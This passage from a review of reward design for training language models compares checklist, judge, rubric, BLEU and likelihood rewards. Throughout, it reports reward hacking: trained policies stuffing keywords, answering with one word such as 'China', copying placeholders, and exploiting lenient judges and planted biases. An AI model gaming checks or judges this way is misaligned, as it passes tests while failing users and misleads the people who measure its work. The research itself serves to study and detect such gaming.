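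The benefit of including programs in the reward was less clear than the theory of computed rewards would suggest. Without them, the policy scored higher on format constraints (68.7 against 64.0) and much lower on content constraints (55.2 against 66.4), roughly the opposite of what one would expect from removing code that checks format. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no preference training, the checklist reward without programs produced higher scores than the full version on FollowBench (55.3 against 51.7) and Arena-Hard (23.1 against 19.4). Some of this may be noise, and some may come from faulty programs, like the one that accepted the garbled Spanish translation.

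The study's design limits its conclusions in two ways. First, each reward also determined the training data, because the team kept only the pairs with the largest score differences under that reward. Second, DPO uses no rollouts, so the policies had little chance to learn to produce text that scores well for bad reasons. The checklist's good results therefore don't show that it would remain reliable under online training.

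### A ranking that people reversed

The benchmarks in the BLEU and checklist comparisons rely heavily on judge models, which can share a reward's biases. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, had people and GPT-4 rate the same set of trained policies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts that ask for explanations and other long answers, with four different rewards:

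- ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a response and a reference share in the same order.
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts through a neural network's representations of their words.
- GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 examples from Skywork's preference data.
- PrefBERT, the team's own scoring model, with 150 million parameters and 19,000 training examples.

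PrefBERT reads a reference answer and a response, and predicts how a rater would score the response from 1 to 5. Training rescales each rating s to a target between 0 and 1, (s − 1)/4, and minimises the squared difference between the model's prediction and that target. The ratings come from two sources. MOCHA contains human judgements of answers, while GPT-4 produced the ratings in the Prometheus collection, although Li and colleagues describe the training data as human ratings.

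PrefBERT compares an answer with a reference without taking the prompt as input. If a user asks for an answer in two sentences, the reward can reflect that constraint only if the reference has two sentences. BLEU has the same limitation, but PrefBERT uses a learned measure of similarity instead of matching words.

GPT-4 rated responses to the full test set. Four authors rated responses to 150 of the test prompts, with the policy names hidden. Both used a scale from 1 to 5 and the same criteria, which included conciseness.

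| Policy | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Supervised tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the GRM and PrefBERT policies practically tied for first place. Human annotators put the PrefBERT policy first and rated the GRM policy below the untrained model. The two policies' responses differ most obviously in length. During training, GRM's reward rose with the number of words, and by step 60 its policy was already writing up to the 1,024-token limit. The annotators found its responses wordy but also incomplete, perhaps because many hit the limit mid-explanation.

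If Li and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 alone, they would have concluded that the two rewards were equally good. The BLEU and checklist studies could be misled in the same way wherever a judge prefers longer or more heavily formatted text. However, the BLEU team read 120 pairs themselves and found no comparable reversal, and their reward-model policy produced shorter responses than their BLEU policy.

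The PrefBERT policy's average human ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, so an overall average of 3.36 can't be right, and the true figure is probably higher. The annotators also ranked the policies for each prompt, and the overall win rates from those rankings are 17.4% for PrefBERT, 17.1% for ROUGE-L, 14.8% for GRM and 12.6% for the starting model. The rankings also show that people preferred PrefBERT to GRM, but they place GRM above the starting model and ROUGE-L almost level with PrefBERT. PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is clearer on the stricter measure of how many responses earned a 4 or 5, at 51% to about 42%.

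ROUGE-L's respectable result is surprising, because its reward rose by only 0.05 during training and GPT-4 rated its policy below the starting model. Li and colleagues describe the policy's responses as generic and sometimes repetitive. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, for instance, the policy defined each one but didn't categorise any. The weak reward may have left a decent model mostly unchanged, which can be better than using a strong reward that trains the wrong behaviour.

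The experiment changed the training labels, the size of the reward model and its access to a reference all at once, so it does not show whether preference labels caused GRM's failure. GRM scored responses without a reference, while PrefBERT compared them with one, which encourages the policy to keep responses near a normal length.

### Rubrics that experts write

Experts can also contribute to a reward by writing a rubric for each prompt instead of choosing between responses. A judge model can then apply the rubric to every response. Writing a rubric takes longer than recording a preference, but one rubric covers all the responses to its prompt. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, too many to compare by hand at each training step.

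*AdvancedIF* (2025), a study from Meta, introduces a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-written rubrics, and a training method. The prompts contain several instructions, refer back to earlier turns of a conversation, or come with a system prompt. The training method generates rubrics for further prompts and uses a judge fine-tuned to check rubric items. Training with this method raised the model's score on the benchmark by 6.7 percentage points.

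That gain was measured on the kind of test most likely to show one, because rubrics define both the reward and the benchmark. A gain over the starting model also doesn't show how well the model would have done if the same experts had spent their time comparing responses instead. To test this, a study would need to have one group of experts spend equal hours writing rubrics and comparing responses, train one policy on the rubrics and another on the preferences, and have different people compare the results.

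## Training runs that game programmatic checks

When code alone computes the reward, a policy can raise its score by following the constraints better or by writing text that no user would accept. Benchmark scores like those from the VerIF ablation don't show what the policy writes, so several other studies also examined the responses.

### Better at constraints, worse at ordinary requests

Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its preference training. The reward for a response was the sum of the checks it passed. In the results below, AlpacaEval 2 covers ordinary requests, and the last three rows test school mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

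| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

None of IFBench's constraint types occurred in training, so the policy learned something more general than IFEval's templates. On IFBench's word-level constraints, its accuracy rose from 7.0 to 48.1. (The paper's introduction gives somewhat smaller overall gains because it compares the policy with the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already had some RLVR.)

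The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, although its prompts have no added constraints. The last three scores moved much less, so the policy seems to have kept most of its knowledge and reasoning while writing answers that the judge rated lower. In a second test, GPT-4.1 rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts, ignoring the constraints. It rated the starting policy higher than the trained one on both benchmarks.

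In one extreme published example, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise daily profit, given that it sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted passages. The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. In the part of the response that the paper prints, the policy only repeats the five required words in bold, which passes every check if the list is repeated often enough.

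Pyatkin and colleagues got worse results when they used the same checks to build preference pairs for DPO. Starting from the model in the table, DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval, slightly below the starting model, while GRPO on the same prompts scored 89.7. Their IFBench scores were close, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO. When training started from the earlier version of Tülu 3 that had only learned from example responses, both methods raised the IFEval score, DPO to 76.9 and GRPO to 85.8.

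One likely reason is that each preference pair needs a response that meets every constraint. The five models that supplied the responses seldom produced one on hard prompts, and 54% of their complete successes were on prompts with one constraint, compared with 2% on prompts with five. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *IFDECORATOR*, where they deliberately selected hard prompts. Even with 64 attempts per prompt, only 20% of the prompts yielded a usable pair, and DPO barely changed the IFEval score. Neither comparison measured response quality, so it is unclear whether DPO policies, which gain less from the checks, also game them less.

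### Quality on prompts where the checks pass

Yoon and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on the same responses. They used GRPO to train five policies on about 95,000 prompts from Pyatkin's group, each with one to five constraints. The reward was the share of constraints met. Four policies came from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The fifth was the Tülu 3 model described above. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated from 1 to 10 how well the policies' IFBench responses answered the request, ignoring the constraints.

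On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings.

On prompts where the starting policy's response broke a constraint and the trained policy's response passed, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some loss is unsurprising there, since the starting policy could write a good answer that ignored the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both responses passed.

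For example, one user asked what a piece of Python code does and required that no word appear more than five times in the answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the function in three sentences, which passed the check and received a quality rating of 7. After training, it responded with only the word "config", which also passed the check but received a rating of 1.

Training can change even a response that already passes, probably in part because each extra sentence could break a constraint, as with the commas in the sky example. The policy also learns from thousands of prompts at once, so behavior that increases reward on difficult prompts can spread to those it already handled well.

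Word-level constraints, which were hardest for the starting policies, showed the largest gain in satisfaction, the largest loss of quality and a marked drop in response length, as the theories of incomplete rewards predict. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Yoon and colleagues used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), so they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with stronger ones. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 0.005 didn't prevent frequent gaming.

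Three benchmarks with specific criteria, FollowBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, give more detailed results. ComplexBench combines constraints through sequences and conditions, such as doing one thing if the text is in English and another if it isn't. Its "utility" score covers whether an answer is useful and factually correct, and its "format" score covers output format and length. The last column below shows how many of nine scores across the three benchmarks rose by any amount after IF-RLVR.

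| Policy | Utility, before and after | Format, before and after | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 | 6 of 9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 | 2 of 9 |

The format score, which is closest to the training checks, rose in four of the five settings. The utility score fell in all five, though by less than a point for Qwen3-4B with thinking.

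### Responses that shrink

Length is a cruder measure than quality, but counting words doesn't require a judge model. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tracked length while training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training constraints that accompany IFBench. The reward was 1 if a response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Every ten steps, the policy answered 200 held-out prompts.

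The median response length fell from 114 words before training to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. The share of responses that were both under 30 words and high-scoring rose from 28.5% at step 180 to 38% at step 390. Half of the responses at step 180 had at most 28 words, so more than a fifth of all responses must have been short even though brevity didn't earn a high score on those prompts.

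In one published transcript, the prompt was for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word may occur more than four times. The policy responded with only the word "China" and received the full reward. By step 390, the responses also included section headings with nothing under them and long repetitions of a single phrase.

The all-or-nothing reward may have made this worse, since a long response loses nearly all its reward for one mistake. But it can't be the whole cause, because Qwen3-1.7B's responses also shrank under a reward that gave partial credit. GRPO doesn't shorten text by itself either. When Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on document-writing tasks whose reward also covered the required content, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. Those tasks call for longer text anyway, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate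 the effect of the reward. A closer control used prompts in IFTrain's format and included content in the reward. Its responses didn't collapse in length either, though its topics still differed.

The shorter responses had little visible effect on benchmark scores. At step 180 the IFTrain policy had gained 5.2 points on IFEval and 16.0 on IFBench, and had lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench. It had even gained 2.8 on LIFT-Bench, the team's own test, where most prompts request documents that follow an outline. A policy that answered everything in 28 words would have scored far worse, so the shrinking was probably strongest on prompts that resembled the training prompts, which had a short request followed by a few mechanical constraints. The large AlpacaEval loss in the Tülu 3 experiment suggests that the damage can spread further in other runs.

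### Ways to pass without answering

The responses in these studies fail in several ways, and only some of these failures result from flaws in the checker.

A policy trained on programmatic checks can follow the format constraint while ignoring the rest of the request. In the IFTrain run, one prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The policy wrote nested quotation marks around ascending numbers and never attempted the problem. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, a user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" as the bullet. The trained policy put the marker before each term but defined none of them.

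Constraints that set a minimum, such as 972 words or five uses of "interview", can lead to **keyword stuffing**, where the model writes long responses with no content because repetition is the easiest way to reach a high count. The flower shop response is the clearest case, and it also fails to answer the request.

Constraints that set a maximum push a policy towards shorter responses. For example, two responses to prompts that limit repetition were just "China" and "config". A policy trained with both minimums and maximums can learn to pad some responses and shorten others, so average length alone would miss some of the gaming.

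Policies can exploit loopholes in the checker. A prompt may ask for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". If the checker only looks for text between the brackets, a policy can copy "<<title>>" from the prompt and pass. Guo and colleagues saw policies copy section markers in the same way, fill lists with dummy entries, and meet count requirements with strings like "p p p".

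A stricter program could reject the copied placeholder, because the response contains no title and so doesn't meet the constraint. No improvement would make the program reject "China", which meets its constraint exactly as written. In the theories' terms, the reward in the second case omits a requirement, and most of the failures here are of that kind.

To measure how often policies use such tricks, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts, called trip wires, and kept them out of training. Each prompt has rules that detect known tricks, such as writing the literal string "<<title>>". The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the response matches at least one rule. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with programs as the only source of reward, this rate peaked at 65.7%. Using a judge model for the soft constraints lowered it slightly, and a separate check of the user's intent lowered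 it much more. A policy trained without the intent check scored 90.0 on IFEval despite a high hack rate.

The prompts are designed to provoke gaming, so the 65.7% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It may also undercount gaming, because the rules can't detect tricks that nobody anticipated.

### How much of the loss is real

Judge models give the quality ratings, and Yoon and colleagues prompted them to rate depth and creativity as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A correct answer in 20 words loses marks for depth. The judge also isn't shown the constraint, so a response that is short at the user's request looks needlessly thin. In the free-form study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 gave high ratings to very long answers that people disliked, and the same bias towards length would exaggerate the loss of quality here.

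I would therefore not read the fall from 4.51 to 2.96 as the size of the drop that users would notice. It is much harder to doubt that there was a real drop, because the word counts and trip wires involve no judge, and "China" is plainly not a chapter of a history book. Judges can also be too lenient. Goldstein and colleagues found that the LIFT-Bench judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators had rejected.

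Another possibility is that the constraints make the answers worse. Roughly one word in twenty in ordinary English is "the", so a writer who may use no word more than four times runs out of "the" after about 80 words. Even a good author would write a short or strange chapter under that rule, and the untrained policy's longer chapter would probably break it. Current frontier models also receive lower quality ratings on IFBench requests with the constraint than without it. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints seem contrived, though they had checked IFBench by hand for outright conflicts with the request.

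This objection applies to the loss of 2.05 points on prompts that went from fail to pass. It doesn't explain the loss of 1.26 points on prompts where the starting policy had already met the constraint with a better answer. If training did equal damage in both groups, about 0.8 of the 2.05 points would come from meeting the constraint and the rest from training. This division is rough because the two groups contain different prompts. The objection doesn't apply to the AlpacaEval loss, since no constraints were present, although that result depends on a judge. When Yoon and colleagues added a likelihood term to the reward, average quality held at 4.59 while constraint satisfaction still rose to 34.64, so at least a moderate gain in constraint satisfaction doesn't require worse answers.

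The narrow range of models is a more serious limit. The policies with measured losses of quality or length have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and all of them trained on artificial combinations of constraints. A larger model might more often produce good answers that also meet the constraints, giving GRPO better answers to reinforce. It might equally find loopholes that small models miss. Qwen3-4B with thinking declined least on the rubric benchmarks, while the Tülu model, with twice as many parameters, declined on seven of the nine scores. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent these losses, at least within this range. Evidence about larger models has to come mainly from released checkpoints, whose developers changed much more than the reward.

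## Training runs that game judges, reference overlap and likelihood

Scores based on a judge model, a reference text or likelihood can reflect omissions that programmatic checks don't detect. But these scores are more error-prone than a word count, and a policy can learn to write text that they rate too highly.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions to find out how much of a rising reward comes from a judge's mistakes. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric items that a single judge marked as met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in the reward.

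The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of each.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of the run, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked around step 250 of 475. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores rose together.

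Some of the gain under the weak judge was still real, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what had changed since the last measurement, 25 steps earlier. A rubric item is *newly credited* if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't then. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted items and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

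| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The medical rate under GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a policy more than four times as large gamed the weak judge about as much.

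The share of new credits that are wrong can rise just because real improvements become rarer. For example, 39 wrong credits are 39% of 100 new credits, but 65% of 60. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of wrong credits also grew, so rarer improvements can't be the whole explanation.

The panel can also be wrong. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 response-item pairs in each subject, taken from other rubrics and other models' responses. Against these labels, the panel members had F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel is therefore more reliable than GPT-4o-mini but hardly more reliable than GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15% to 28% under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders.

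The two policies also differed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept nearly all of its gain.

The judge's wrongly given credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a response gave a drug's dose when the item also required the maximum per day. In 35%, the judge inferred something that was not in the response. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, with almost the same split among the three groups.

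Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also tested a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to write without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward gave no such signal, since it kept rising after the policy had stopped improving.

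### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Even a judge that applied every rubric item correctly could reward a bad response if the rubric left out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one, with and without the rubric. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

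In ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses had become 2.8 times as long.

This result is unsurprising given how the rubrics are weighted. They contain about 26 items per prompt, and 90.2% of the weight goes to items that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% goes to items that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. Training raised the share of inclusion items met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence items met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every false or pointless sentence a policy might add.

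These comparisons had no human raters, and the prompt for the ratings without a rubric favored shorter answers. It listed conciseness as a quality to score and instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That would exaggerate the trained policy's loss in those ratings. It wouldn't explain why the number of incorrect claims rose during training, although models also counted those claims.

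The stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

### Biases planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which of a judge's preferences the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature could be certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two prompt sets, VerIF's training set and HealthBench.

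In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the biased reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, blessings on VerIF's prompts and layout on HealthBench, the policy didn't take up the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features appeared too rarely in the policy's responses for training to reinforce them often.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good responses. On VerIF's prompts, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful responses, and their use rose sharply around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and its use rose sharply only around step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits GRPO, which gives every token in a rewarded response the same credit.

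Once exploitation began, it spread fast, except for the layout feature. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias towards a feature that is hard to produce may therefore do less damage.

Training with the exploited bonus also made the model worse at following instructions. The self-praising policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy without a bonus 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the gamed policy.

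Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the log of prompts, responses and scores and tries to identify when gaming began. Planting a bias lets the experimenters grade the detector, because they know which feature to look for and can date its spread. Natural biases will probably be harder to find, because real judges have many small preferences at once. The planted bias adds a bonus of 0.5, which is large when any response with an ordinary score above 0.5 counts as a success.

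### A faulty check beside an exact one

The "ordinary" score in that experiment still came from a language model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead chose a task in which a program can compute the true score of every rollout. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can go through them all and determine exactly which features mattered. An explanation scores well if it names those features and few others.

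The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on several deliberately faulty versions of this check, while the exact version scored every rollout in the background. The untrained model's true score was 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | True score after training | Features named per explanation, end of training |
|---|---|---|
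| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.667, 0.639 | 7.5, 8.6 |
| Counts only the relevant features named | 0.692 | 7.4 |
| Looks only at "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 4.6 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 4.3, 4.5 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 3.3, 4.5 |
| A language model reads off the features | 0.865 | 4.2 |

Two of the faulty checks had no penalty for naming irrelevant features, and the policy learned to name nearly everything. In the first of these runs, the final policy scored 0.940 on the faulty check, but its true score was 0.667. When the check looked only at the decision, almost every rollout was already right, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward and the policy learned nothing from them. The outdated rules often produced the wrong score, but they usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style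 training depends mostly on the ranking.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check scores the worse of two explanations higher. This *selection error*, combined with whether the check scores too high or too low on average, predicted fairly well which runs would go wrong. With selection error and the amount of usable feedback held equal, checks that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too low. This agrees with the earlier argument from GRPO's arithmetic that false passes are worse than false failures. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics that found the reverse for random errors, so the argument may apply mainly to systematic ones.

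The size of the damage is uncertain. The check that ignored superfluous features lowered the policy's score by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with other software, models and settings. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run with an easy task. The judge only had to list the features that an explanation named, and a formula computed the score. Judging tone or clarity leaves much more room for error.

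### Precise checks or broader ones

If policies exploit judges this readily, a developer might do better to train only on constraints that code can check. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Precision over Diversity*, using VerIF's training data. They split the data into constraints checked by code and constraints judged by Qwen3-32B, then trained four models on each part and on the mixture. The scores below are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

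| Starting model | Before | Code-checkable only | Judge-scored only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, the code-checkable constraints consistently outperformed the mixture, but in these results they scored higher with two models and lower with the other two, always by less than a point. Three of the five benchmarks also contain only code-checkable constraints, which favours that part of the data. On CFBench, which has many other kinds, the mixture scored higher with two models and tied with two. Code-checkable constraints more clearly outperformed judge-scored ones, with a higher average for all four models, although they made up less than a quarter of the data.

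Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge. When Qwen3-32B assessed all of a prompt's judge-scored constraints at once, it caught only 20.9% of the responses that experts had marked as non-compliant. QwQ-32B, the judge in VerIF, caught 33.1%. Assessing one constraint at a time raised these rates to 54.7% and 57.5%. Code caught 81.2% of the violations of the constraints it can check.

The paper also interprets its training curves as evidence of gaming, because the policy trained with judge-scored constraints earned about 4% more reward than the one trained with code-checkable constraints but did 2% worse on tests. This is weak evidence, since the rewards came from different prompts and a lenient judge gives high scores even to a policy that hasn't learned to game it.

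In another experiment, they trained on code-checkable constraints but randomly gave some responses a full pass regardless of the check. Test scores didn't fall when up to 10% of responses got these passes. Random passes aren't tied to any feature of the text, so the policy can't learn to get more of them. It can learn to exploit a judge that always accepts a mention of the topic, even if that judge's overall error rate is the same.

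The argument for broader coverage is that code can't assess most of what people ask for. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* notes that rewards restricted to verifiable instructions ignore qualities such as style and whether a response stays on topic. Results from training on checks alone vary widely. Training on Zeng's code-checkable constraints raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FollowBench score from 61.4 to 69.0. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, training on programmatic checks lowered FollowBench scores by about six points for two policies and changed them by little more than a point for the other three.

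The prompts may account for much of this difference. VerIF's constraints describe answers that already existed, so an ordinary good answer can usually meet them. Yoon's training set had more than four times as many prompts as VerIF's whole dataset, and many of its constraints were artificial and easiest to meet with very little text. Zeng's benchmarks don't rate how well responses answer the request, so a loss of quality in the policies trained only on code-checkable constraints could have gone unnoticed.

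Zeng and colleagues trained their best policies on both code-checkable and judge-scored constraints, with at most one judge-scored constraint per prompt. They dropped prompts on which a trial run never earned any reward. The average score rose to 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70.6 for the 32-billion-parameter one, well above the scores for the mixture. With the larger model, each training step took 8.2 minutes, compared with 19.6 for the mixture. The team accepts that diverse constraints can help if the reward stays precise.

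A stronger judge should therefore remove much of the disagreement over whether to include judge-scored constraints. Code can also do some of the grading. In *Gaia2*, a benchmark of assistants that act in a simulated phone, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic graders with human labels. Only 53% of the attempts that a language model passed on its own were successful according to those labels, compared with 99% of the attempts passed by a grader that added exact checks of the actions. But better grading was not enough in the medical experiment. GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics about as well as the panel did, yet the policy still learned to write long answers with more errors because the rubrics gave those errors so little weight.

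### Overviews in place of answers

Similarly, some early checklist-trained policies wrote overviews instead of answers. An overview can do well on a checklist because it mentions each required point. For the sky prompt, a judge that accepts a mention of a topic would pass "This answer will cover scattering, wavelength and sunsets" on all three topics, even though it explains none of them.

The direct-answer item that the team added to every checklist can't rule this out, because it is only one part of a weighted average. If a checklist has five other items of equal weight, an overview that passes all five but fails the added item scores 83, the same as a real answer that misses one of the five. Giving no reward to responses that fail the added item would separate the two.

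Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often the overviews occurred or how a policy performed without the extra item, so the item's effect is hard to judge. They mention a 2023 project that had a similar problem and added three fixed instructions to its reward model in every case. Fixed items help only against failures someone has already seen, and the same fallible judge has to apply them.

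### Likelihood and repetition

A likelihood reward needs no judge. Yoon and colleagues tried adding the term that they had found missing from programmatic checks, the likelihood of the response given the request alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, the reward was

r = v + 0.1 · exp(ℓ)

where v is the share of constraints met and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the response when it sees only the request. A response that met no constraint got no bonus.

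| | Before training | Checks only | Checks and likelihood bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 22.2 | 41.4 | 36.8 |
| Response quality (1 to 10) | 3.98 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| Average log-probability | −1.50 | −5.91 | −0.68 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 152 | 1,677 |

The bonus prevented the very short and improbable responses that checks alone produced, but the responses became long and repetitive instead, and their quality was slightly lower still. Only 17.7% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

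Repetition raises the average log-probability because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase once the text has already repeated it. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5. If the policy adds 300 tokens of repetition at −0.2 each, the average rises to about −0.53, even though the response is much less useful.

The result is more striking because the bonus was small. At the average log-probabilities in the table, it would have grown from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting one of five constraints is worth 0.2. However, if all eight rollouts for a prompt meet the same constraints, only the bonus distinguishes them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. A small weight therefore doesn't stop the bonus from driving training once the policy has learned the main task. Yoon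 and colleagues then limited the likelihood that the reward favours.

### What BLEU and ROUGE leave open

Zeng and colleagues suggest that BLEU could replace judges because it is deterministic. It is also resistant to repetition and padding, because it caps the credit for repeated words and measures the share of the output's word sequences that match the reference. The policy doesn't see the reference during training, so it can't copy it.

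A policy can still raise its expected overlap by using phrases likely to appear in any reference. Li and colleagues' ROUGE-L policy may have done this when it gave generic answers, though its reward hardly rose. The older translation and summarisation systems give more reason for concern, because their overlap scores often rose while their text got worse.

Chang and colleagues found no such decline in the BLEU policy, but they tested only finished policies. They didn't compare BLEU with human ratings during training, the kind of comparison that exposed the weak judge in the medical experiment. They also didn't check for the error that overlap is worst at catching, where a response copies the reference's usual wording but gets the one decisive word wrong.

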